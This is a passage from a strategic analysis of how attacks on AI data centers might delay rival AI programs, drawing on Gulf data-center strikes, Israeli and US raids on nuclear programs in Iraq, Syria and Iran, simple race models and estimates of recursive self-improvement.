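The attacker can respond by cutting the connections instead. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, said protection has to cover substations, cable routes and undersea links as well as the data halls, according to Gulf News' *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI*. Four sites also need four sets of guards and air defenses. The extra cost makes the most sense for a developer that expects a serious attack.

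### Shooting down drones and building underground

Amazon's sites had guards, fences and cameras, which offer no protection against aircraft. EnterpriseAM lists nets and jamming among the cheaper defenses, and missile interceptors and underground construction among the expensive ones. The UAE is considering most of these, along with blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Each addition makes a site less profitable, and part of the Gulf's appeal was cheap computing.

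Air defense works much better when the targets are spread out. If defenders stop 90 percent of drones and an attacker sends 20 at one campus, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If the same computers are split among five equally well-defended sites and the attacker sends four drones at each, each site has a 34 percent chance of being hit. The chance that all five are hit is 0.34⁵, less than half a percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others, but the example shows why the UAE would want both dispersal and interceptors.

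One drone getting through would not destroy a gigawatt campus, which consists of many buildings, but it might stop the whole campus if it hit a shared substation. In Bahrain, a near miss cut the power to an entire zone.

The largest data centers in the United States are thousands of kilometers from Iran and China, too far for ordinary drones launched from either country. Drones launched nearby could still reach them. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks inside Russia and used them to hit bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. A state could try the same against a data center in Texas, but attacking American territory would carry a far greater risk of war than Iran, which was already being bombed, took by hitting a company's buildings in the Gulf.

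The UAE is also considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. This is practical at a small scale, and companies in several countries already run data centers in old mines and bunkers. Putting a gigawatt of chips underground is much harder, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that has to reach the surface, where an attacker can target the cooling equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that underground construction is also too slow for a developer in a race. The UAE seems to recognize these limits, since it would reserve the mountains for its most sensitive data.

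### How long rebuilding would take

Nobody has had to rebuild a frontier training site after an attack, so any estimate of the rebuilding time is an inference from how long companies take to build new sites. Amazon's nine months in the Gulf are a poor guide because they partly reflect an unfinished war and Amazon's decision to put other work first. The owner of a frontier site would probably make rebuilding it the top priority.

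Chips need not be the slowest part for a very large buyer. Amazon says it installs one AI chip every 14 seconds, according to a Kannada-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). If a chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 1-gigawatt site holds 500,000. Amazon would need 81 days to install that many at its current rate. If it used only the two million Nvidia chips it plans to add over the next two years, it would need six months. Either way, it would have to send every new chip to one site, delaying its other projects. A smaller company would be further back in Nvidia's queue and would also need the money. The *Journal* put the cost of AI data centers at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, nearly a quarter of Amazon's infrastructure budget for 2026.

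Construction can be quick when a suitable building already exists. In 2024 xAI said it had installed its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, using gas turbines on trailers because the grid could not yet supply enough power. The first parts of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were running a little over a year after construction began in June 2024. Work on Stargate UAE began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the total, were due in the last quarter of 2026.

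Large transformers, which reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use, may take the longest to replace. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited 128 weeks on average, about two and a half years. Manufacturers also make large cooling units to order, but usually within months. An owner can avoid much of this wait by storing spares, as EnterpriseAM suggests, or by taking equipment from a site still under construction.

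| Damage to a 1-gigawatt site | Inferred time to rebuild | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some power or cooling equipment, with spares available | 2 weeks to 3 months | Inspection, cleaning and installation |
| Most of the chips, with the buildings and power supply usable | 4 to 12 months | Deliveries of new chips |
| The whole site, with spare transformers or on-site generators | 12 to 24 months | Construction |
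| The whole site, with no spare transformers | 24 to 36 months | The wait for transformers |

The lower figures are for an owner with plenty of money and priority with suppliers. The upper figures could be too low if a government delays repairs to investigate, or if the same attack damaged other sites whose owners are ordering the same parts.

The delay to the AI program should usually be shorter than these times. A developer with spare capacity at another site might resume training within days. If it had none, it could move chips over from serving customers, losing revenue but possibly avoiding months of delay. A developer with nearly all its chips in one place would have to wait until most of the rebuilding was done.

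All of this assumes the attacker stops. Bahrain lost its second zone about a month after the first, before Amazon had repaired anything. An attacker with enough drones could wait until an owner had nearly rebuilt a $50 billion site and then hit it again. The owner would then have to decide whether to build it a third time.

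## Bombing nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran

No state has yet bombed a data center to stop an AI program, but several have bombed nuclear sites to stop a weapons program. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Enough time has passed since the older attacks to compare what the attackers hoped for with what the targeted countries did next.

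A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, and centrifuges raise that share to about 90 percent for a bomb. Attackers have mostly aimed at reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and take years to build.

### Iraq's Osirak reactor

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor called Osirak. Iraq had wanted a type that could make plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France refused to supply it. Israel tried diplomacy, then sabotage, including a 1979 bombing that damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak before it had started operating.

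Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, has estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who served on the US National Security Council, thought it delayed Iraq just long enough that Saddam Hussein had no bomb during the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections kept him from building one. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, cites both men and disagrees with them.

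How long the raid delayed Iraq depends on how soon Osirak could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The Israelis expected the reactor to make 8 kilograms a year, the French 4, the Iraqis 2 and the CIA 1. If it had started in early 1982 and nobody had stopped Iraq from taking the plutonium, Iraq would have had enough for a bomb by late 1982 on the Israeli figure, or by 1987 on the CIA's. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, and in 1990 its leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, expected to have enough for one bomb in 1993 or 1994. On these assumptions, the raid delayed Iraq in getting enough material for a bomb by roughly six to eleven years.

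France or international inspectors would probably have stopped Iraq from using the Osirak reactor to make a bomb. To divert one bomb's worth of plutonium, workers would have had to move radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times while French technicians were on site, and France could have cut off the fuel. If Osirak would never have produced a bomb, Israel gained no time by destroying it.

The raid may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Saddam released Jafar from detention and later put him in charge. According to Reiter, the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq let international inspectors keep checking the ruined reactor while it secretly built other plants,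 which the KGB taught it to disguise and disperse.

Sources disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons program before 1981. Reiter reports that in 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but this comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability several others have questioned. The larger effort after the raid is better established. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) notes that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, also concluded that losing Osirak pushed Iraq into secret enrichment.

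Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defense of the raid. He argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, a harder route that had not produced a bomb by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower, but finds that Iraq still reached the threshold of a weapons capability within a decade. Reiter adds that Iraq had not yet solved other problems, such as the explosives that compress a bomb's core. Iraq would therefore probably not have had a bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not attacked Osirak.

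Iraq's program ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait. The American-led coalition bombed nuclear sites in 1991 but missed significant parts of the program because it did not know about them. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that international inspectors then destroyed the rest and prevented Iraq from rebuilding. Israel could not have planned on any of this when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

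### Why Syria did not rebuild

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The Syrian government denied that it had been a reactor and demolished what remained. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the new government let inspectors examine the site. In September 2026 Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, said the reactor had been almost complete and lacked only its fuel, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026).

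Much of that fuel survived the attack. Inspectors found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, about 55 of them in fuel rods, at a site that Syria first disclosed in July 2026. Assad had therefore kept the fuel for 17 years after the raid without building another reactor.

Ramberg says Syria lacked the scientific capacity to rebuild. The reactor closely followed a North Korean design, and North Korea had helped to build it, according to Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026). Syria would have needed the same help again, this time with foreign intelligence agencies looking for it. The IAEA also found no working reprocessing plant, as Népszava's *Hetvenhárom tonna urán került elő Szíriában* (2026) reports. Syria would probably have had to build one before it could extract plutonium for a bomb.

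The civil war that began in 2011 made a new reactor even less likely. But Syria had more than three years to start again before the war, and there is no sign that it did. It also didn't retaliate. Israel kept quiet about the raid until 2018, and Assad denied having a reactor, so he could avoid responding without publicly backing down.

### What attacks on nuclear sites have achieved

The raid on Syria prompted the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps to compile a list of every known attack on a nuclear program since 1941. They also included cases in which a state seriously considered attacking but decided against it, so they could look for what distinguished those cases from the attacks.

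*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) is a statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they felt highly threatened, especially by an authoritarian country they had fought before. An earlier version by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) challenges the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. That may encourage a state that wants to threaten a rival's AI program, but the target countries in the study had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

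In their second study, published in 2011, the two researchers examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They considered what each attack destroyed, estimates of how long such facilities take to build, and indirect effects, such as foreign suppliers withdrawing. They found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

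The better record of peacetime attacks comes from only two raids, Israel's on Iraq and Syria. The time needed to rebuild a target can also be a misleading measure of how long a raid delays a bomb. Osirak might have taken years to rebuild, but its loss would have delayed an Iraqi bomb only if the reactor could have helped to make one.

The second study also found that attacks worked best long before the target was close to a bomb, when other countries are least likely to accept them as legitimate. If AI follows the nuclear pattern, the most effective attack under MAIM might have to come while the project still looks like an ordinary group of data centers.

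In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their results to Iran. They expected an attack there to achieve less than the attacks on Iraq and Syria had, because Iran had many sites, possibly including secret ones, and enough experts of its own to rebuild quickly.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22, striking Iran's main enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as well as Isfahan. Isfahan had plants for converting uranium into other forms and tunnels where Iran stored much of its most enriched material. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program, but officials and agencies estimated that they had set it back by anywhere from months to many years.

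| Source and date | Estimate | What it mainly covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A delay of a few months | Centrifuges and uranium thought to have survived |
| Grossi, June 2025 | Months to resume enrichment | Getting some centrifuges running again |
| CIA director, June 2025 | Years to rebuild | The main sites that the strikes destroyed |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | A delay of many years | Nuclear sites and other parts of the weapons program |
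| Pentagon, July 2025 | A delay of one to two years, probably closer to two | The program as a whole |
| US intelligence, reported in May 2026 | 9 to 12 months to a bomb, up from 3 to 6 | Enriching the uranium and building the weapon |

Most of these figures are compatible. Iran could restart a few centrifuges within months and still need years to replace Natanz and Fordow. The last row covers the shortest route to one bomb, which does not require those two plants. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) attributes that estimate to three people who spoke to Reuters. By that estimate, the attack added about six months to the shortest route.

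Iran could make a bomb from the surviving uranium without rebuilding its large plants. Before the strikes it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. That was enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, by the IAEA's measure of about 42 kilograms per bomb. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes well over nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A single group of 174 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges could do the rest for one bomb in about three weeks. Iran had installed about 20,000 centrifuges of all kinds, so an attacker who destroyed 99 percent of them might still leave enough, if those left were advanced ones and Iran had somewhere to run them.

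Iran would then have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon around it, which would take most of the 9 to 12 months. The loss of know-how matters more at this stage, because Israel had killed many of the scientists who specialized in this work and destroyed records of it. Bombing enrichment plants and killing weapons designers can delay different steps, and if Iran can work on both at once, the slower one determines when it has a bomb.

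### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, hitting nuclear sites and many other targets. Two months later, the American estimate was still 9 to 12 months, partly because the new campaign had concentrated on Iran's leaders, armed forces and weapons industry, according to LB.ua's *Reuters* (2026). Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said Iran probably still had all its nuclear material, buried too deep for American weapons to reach. The US government had considered sending troops to get it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw more benefit in the war, because Iran would find it harder to defend its nuclear sites after losing air defenses.

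An estimate of 9 to 12 months measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, so it can stay the same for years if Iran does nothing. It doesn't show how much later Iran will actually have one. American intelligence and the IAEA believe Iran stopped developing warheads in 2003, and nobody outside its government knows whether it has decided to start again.

On October 28, 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged site, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This fits the view in the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* that Iran, like Iraq and Syria, is unlikely to restart successfully. But Iraq is a poor precedent, because by 1991 it had built a larger program than the one that was bombed.

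Iran may also be working where inspectors cannot see. On June 12, 2025, it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or condition. Another buried site, Pickaxe Mountain, caused new alarm in September, and Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

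Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. They have since returned to the Bushehr power plant but not to the bombed sites, and they cannot say where the 440.9 kilograms are. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) adds that the United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. On November 15 Iran said it would not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Three days later Grossi said he could not confirm that the program was peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

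The attackers damaged Iran's program but lost much of their ability to see what was left. If Iran restarts the program in secret, they may notice too late or bomb the wrong place.

### What makes the damage last

| | Iraq, 1981 | Iraq, 1991 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One reactor | Many, some unknown to the attackers | One reactor | Several, including one at an unknown location |
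| Foreign help | France did not rebuild, but others sold enrichment equipment | Sanctions cut off supplies | Depended on North Korea | Needs little |
| Skills at home | Growing | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Will to rebuild | Rose after the attack | Contained by inspections and sanctions | No sign of an attempt | Unclear |
| What followed | Inspectors saw only what Iraq declared | Inspectors destroyed what bombs had missed | Syria demolished the site | New strikes, but no inspection of bombed sites |
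| Result | A larger, secret program | No bomb | No new reactor | No visible rebuilding by October 2026 |

Osirak and al-Kibar were easy to destroy because Iraq and Syria each had only one site. Iraq's nuclear program recovered and Syria's did not, seemingly because of differences in skills, money and the will to continue. Iraq had physicists and oil revenue, while Syria had relied on North Korea for a finished design.

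Losing a supplier can delay a nuclear program longer than bomb damage does. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished power reactor at Bushehr. Its German builder never returned, and Russia eventually completed the plant, which began producing electricity in 2011. American pressure and Iran's isolation also kept the Germans away, so the bombing explains only part of the delay. A target can sometimes find another supplier. France did not rebuild Osirak, but Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany.

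A country's nuclear skills and its will to rebuild after an attack affect each other. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country at an early stage may give up after an attack because rebuilding costs too much. A country that can already enrich uranium needs less time to recover, and its nuclear officials have more reason to demand that it rebuild. She warned that attacking Iran could therefore speed up an Iranian bomb. This has not visibly happened, but there has also been no lasting peace in which Iran could rebuild. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran tried to use its closeness to a bomb as a deterrent and triggered an attack instead. Iran's leaders might conclude either that they should have stopped earlier or that they should have finished building a bomb.

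Repeated strikes can keep a target from rebuilding, but only at sites the attacker can find and reach. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution. Ramberg wrote in 2012 that if Iran would not openly give up its suspect activities, its opponents would have to get inspectors to eliminate them or be ready to attack several times. Iraq after 1991 supports his point about inspectors, but Iraq had lost a war and was under heavy sanctions. A country that has not been defeated can refuse inspections, as Iran has.

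### How far the comparison with AI holds

China and the United States resemble Iran more than Syria. Both have many sites and thousands of skilled people, and both governments consider AI too important to abandon after one attack. However, China, like Syria, depends on foreign suppliers, in its case for the best chips and chipmaking machines. The effects of an attack on its data centers would therefore last longest if those suppliers refused to replace what it lost. The United States could keep buying new chips as long as Taiwan's factories were running.

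Enriched uranium, like model weights, is the result of a long industrial process and can survive the destruction of the plant that made it. But each bomb Iran built would use up some of its uranium, while a developer can copy its weights freely. If spies cannot locate nearly half a tonne of uranium, they have little hope of finding every copy of a file.

The weights lose their value much faster, however. Uranium enriched in 2025 will be just as useful in 2035, but an AI model from 2025 will be far behind its rivals long before then. To stay competitive, a developer has to keep training new models, which takes many chips. Iran could finish a bomb with a small fraction of its old centrifuges, but nobody has shown that a developer could train a competitive model with 1 percent of its old chips. Destroying an AI program's hardware could therefore set it back more than destroying enrichment plants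 set back Iran, until the developer replaced the chips or learned to manage with fewer.

Success also means different things in the two contests. Iran needs the same amount of uranium for a bomb whatever Israel does. An AI program may need to stay close to a competitor that is still improving, so the same six-month delay can matter a great deal or hardly at all.

The nuclear record is least useful for predicting whether the United States or China would attack the other. No nuclear-armed state has bombed another's main nuclear program. The United States considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. David Rodman notes that Iraq fired at least one missile at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons by then, but Iraq had none and was already at war with a much stronger coalition.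 The states that destroyed reactors or enrichment plants could expect retaliation with missiles, drones or terrorism. An attack on the main AI program of China or the United States would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than any of the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran did.

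## When a delay is as good as a removal

Most of the targets in these cases recovered in some form, within a few days to several years. Many could also retaliate, or had a government that could do so for them.

| Target | What the attacker hit | Delay | How the target recovered | Could it shoot back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI companies, since 2022 | Access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Months, though nobody can isolate the effect of the controls | Rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips | Yes, through China's rare-earth controls |
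| ZTE, 2018 | American parts | 89 days | The United States lifted the ban | Only through the Chinese government |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Machines and engineers for a new factory | Several years | Reportedly makes memory for Huawei | Only through the Chinese government |
| Huawei, from 2019 | Chips made by TSMC | About three years | Chips made by SMIC | Only through the Chinese government |
| Natanz, 2009 and 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | From weeks to two years, depending on the estimate | Replaced the machines | Yes, with hackers |
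| OpenAI, 2025 | Four researchers, whom Meta hired | None visible | The rest of its staff carried on | Yes, by hiring from Meta |
| Amazon's Gulf data centers, 2026 | Buildings, power and machines | Days for customers with good backups, over eight months for the sites | Customers moved to other regions | Amazon could not, but the United States was already bombing Iran |
| Iraq, 1981 | One unfinished reactor | Disputed, from none to 15 years | Built a larger, secret program | Not for ten years |
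| Syria, 2007 | One nearly finished reactor | Permanent so far | Never built another | Did not try |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Enrichment plants and scientists | About six months on the shortest route to a bomb, longer for the whole program | No visible rebuilding by October 2026 | Yes, with missiles and drones |

These delays are hard to compare, because ZTE lost sales, Natanz lost centrifuges and OpenAI lost staff. Their length also doesn't show whether the attacker gained anything. Eighty-nine days can decide a close race, while ten years make no difference if the target was never going to finish, as may have been true of Iraq's reactor. A delay has the same effect as a removal when the race ends before the target rejoins it.

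### A race between three programs

Suppose three AI programs, X, Y and Z, are 24, 30 and 42 months away from a threshold, such as building their first AI that can do AI research without human help. Each progresses at a steady pace, and a hit delays its target by a fixed number of months. The numbers are invented, and a real race would be much less regular.

| What happens | X arrives in month | Y arrives in month | Z arrives in month | Result |
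|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shoots | 24 | 30 | 42 | X wins by 6 months |
| Y delays X by 4 months | 28 | 30 | 42 | X wins by 2 |
| Y delays X by 9 months | 33 | 30 | 42 | Y wins by 3 |
| Z delays X by 9 months | 33 | 30 | 42 | Y wins by 3, and Z is 12 behind it |
| X and Y delay each other by 20 months | 44 | 50 | 42 | Z wins by 2 |

When Z delays X by nine months, Y takes first place without doing anything. Z gains too, because it is now 12 months behind the leader instead of 18. But a six-month delay would have helped Z just as much, because it would have put X back at month 30, level with Y. Any further delay to X benefits only Y. To get closer to the lead, Z would have to hit Y as well.

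Like the weakest player in the truel, Z does best if X and Y fight each other. In the truel, one successful shot between the two stronger players removes one of them. Here, Z can win only if X loses more than 18 months and Y loses more than 12. If they delay each other by ten months, X arrives in month 34 and Y in month 40, and Z is still last.

### How long one delay must be

Arriving first may be worth little if the next program arrives a few weeks later. The leader gains lasting control only if it is so far ahead that nobody can catch up or resist. The decisive margin, M, is the length of that lead in months, if such a lead exists.

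Let L be the target's lead over the shooter and D the delay that the shot causes. The shot first has to cancel the target's lead and then put the shooter ahead by more than the decisive margin, so it acts as a removal if

D > L + M.

X leads Y by six months. If a 12-month lead is decisive, Y has to delay X by more than 18 months to gain one. If Y delays X by 19 months, X arrives in month 43, 13 months after Y. X may have repaired everything by then, but Y already has a decisive lead.

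To win, Z would need to delay X by more than 30 months and Y by more than 24. Delaying X alone would not be enough, because Y would still arrive 12 months before Z.

The leader has a much easier task. When X shoots at Y, L is minus six because the target is behind the shooter, and a delay of just over six months makes X's lead decisive. The United States is in roughly this position with its chip controls. If American developers lead by six months, and the rule on rented chips delays Chinese companies by another six, the lead grows to 12 months. China would need to impose a delay three times as long to gain the same lead over the United States. A follower therefore has a reason to shoot early, before the leader extends its lead.

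Return fire makes removal harder. If X answers by delaying Y by R months, Y's shot must satisfy D − R > L + M. If R is ten months, Y must delay X by more than 28 months instead of 18. Even if Y does so, it arrives in month 40, only two months before Z, so it has removed X but still has no decisive lead over Z.

### How often an attacker must shoot

An attacker that cannot cause an 18-month delay with one shot may cause it with several. Suppose it fires every t months, each shot hits with probability p, and each hit costs the target D months. The average loss per shot is pD months, so the target progresses at the rate

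1 − pD/t,

where 1 is its normal pace. If the result is negative, the rate is zero, because the target has stopped.

With p = 0.5 and D = 6, each shot delays the target by three months on average. If the shots come 12 months apart, the target progresses at 0.75 of its normal pace. X would then need 24/0.75 = 32 months to reach the threshold, and Y would win by two months. If the shots come every three months, the target makes no progress on average.

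With a decisive margin of 12 months, Y only has to keep X from arriving before month 42, not stop it completely. X's rate must therefore fall below 24/42, or about 0.57, which Y achieves if it fires more often than once every seven months. Six shots in 42 months would hit three times on average and delay X by the same 18 months as before. The actual number of hits could easily be higher or lower, so Y would want to fire more often than that.

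The formula overstates the attacker's effect when shots come close together, because it assumes that every hit adds six months, even if the target is still repairing the last one. If a new hit only restarts the repairs and shots come every three months, X can work during any three-month period when the last two shots both missed, which happens a quarter of the time. Its rate is then 0.25 instead of zero, and it reaches the threshold in 96 months. That is still far too late to matter if Y reaches the threshold in month 30, so Y can remove X from the race without stopping it permanently.

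The target will also try to reduce D by storing spare parts and distant copies of its models, and p by improving its defenses. If it halves both, each shot delays it by 0.75 × 1 month on average, and the attacker would have to fire about every three weeks to stop it. An attacker could do this with hackers for a while, but could hardly do it with missiles, because by then the two would be at war.

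A shot also has to land before the target crosses the threshold. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that attacks on a leader's AI program work only if they come early, because a leader far enough ahead has already trained its most capable models.

### The case for a margin of months

Nobody knows how large the decisive margin is. Y needs to delay X by more than nine months if the margin is three months, and by more than 42 months if it is three years, which is longer than Huawei took to replace its most important supplier. If no lead is ever decisive, no delay can be as good as a removal.

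Those who expect a short margin mostly base that view on the prospect of automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds one AI able to do excellent research at 100 times human speed and then runs 10,000 copies. They point out that even a tenfold speedup in progress would fit ten years of AI development into one, and they do not assume the full millionfold speedup.

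Such a speedup would make a short lead far more valuable. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its rival and then works ten times as fast. In those six months it makes five years of progress at the old pace. When the rival automates its own research, it also speeds up tenfold and remains six months behind. But its AI is now as far behind the leader's as a five-year delay would have left it before automation.

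If dominance requires a lead of G months at the old pace of research, and automation makes research s times as fast, a lead of G/s months is enough. With G = 60, the required lead is five years without automation, two and a half years when research is twice as fast, and six months when it is ten times as fast. Hendrycks and colleagues think a first mover's advantage could last for years or indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a similar view from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

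Everything then depends on how much faster research really becomes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI already improves itself enough to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their calculation follows an improvement around the loop:

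1. A 1 percent improvement in training algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
2. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, 0.065 points makes it about 1 percent more productive.
3. Research that is 1 percent more productive eventually leads to another 1 percent improvement in algorithms.

At 15 percent per point, each improvement therefore produces another of the same size. Above that rate, the improvements grow and progress keeps accelerating, while below it they shrink and the acceleration dies out.

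The best available figure is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16 = 0.087 per point. An initial 1 percent improvement would then lead to another 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent, so AI would more than double the effect of the original improvement without setting off a runaway process.

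Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, which would make the feedback even weaker. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the figure would be 17 percent, already above the threshold. Some evidence suggests such a recent increase. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In tests from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, its Mythos Preview model beat people at making AI research decisions 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

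Two members of the team repeated these cautions in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. They called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that could prevent one, such as shortages of data or of compute for experiments.

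The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR also had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The models contributed little. This is weaker evidence against automated research than it seems, because people had already improved the program dozens of times and the models had at most $10,000 to spend. METR roughly estimates that human researchers need about $2,500 for each additional percentage point, so they would have gained only about four points with the same budget.

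### The case for a margin of years

A state can have much better AI than its rivals and still be unable to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI may advance in many small steps, none of which gives the leader control over a rival one step behind. In their example, an AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The size of the gap would then matter much more than being first to any particular level.

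The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that a lead of a few months has almost no military value, because armed forces need years to absorb the technology. A state that gets a better model in January may still be testing it, training officers to use it and rewriting its plans when its rival gets an equivalent model in July.

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to dominance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani said that to disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and missile silo at nearly the same moment. It could not test the attack first, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The state could instead try to cut the rival's communications or shoot down its missiles, but either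 would also have to work almost perfectly.

Wealth doesn't solve this problem. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still cannot force it to do much. The United States also had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union and did not use that advantage to impose its will.

Pimpale thinks AI could remove this protection by the mid-2030s, mainly by lowering the cost of defense. Today, a missile might cost $1 million and the interceptor that stops it $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI does most of the design work, the leading state could build interceptors much more cheaply while its rival still pays the old price for missiles. The leading state could also afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

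He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. In his example of the balance tipping, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would still help, but the rival could respond with more missiles or cheap decoys.

The leader would also need time to build all this, and its rivals could watch. Suppose it takes 36 months to build a submarine-tracking network. A rival that gets equally good AI nine months later and needs 24 months to develop decoys has them ready in month 33, before the network works. In this example, the nine-month lead in AI gives the leader no military advantage. If the decoys take 48 months, however, the rival's submarines are vulnerable for 21 months.

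Winter-Levy called such periods windows of vulnerability and thought that very fast AI progress would make them more likely. The leader might also improve its intelligence analysis without building anything that others could see, so the rival might not start on countermeasures in time. American forces were good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, though never good enough to destroy them all at once.

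The two sides disagree partly because one measures the technical gap and the other measures the leader's safety from retaliation. Automated research could turn a six-month lead into a very large technical gap, but the leader might still need years to make itself safe from retaliation. On present evidence, a lead of a few months in AI does not look decisive between nuclear powers. That judgment depends on AI giving only a fairly small boost to AI research, and the boost seems to be growing.

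A government deciding whether to attack also has to consider what its rivals believe. If China thinks the decisive margin is three months, it may attack an American project that would never have given the United States control over China. An American president who thinks the margin is ten years may see the same attack as unprovoked.

### How a delayed program can copy the leader

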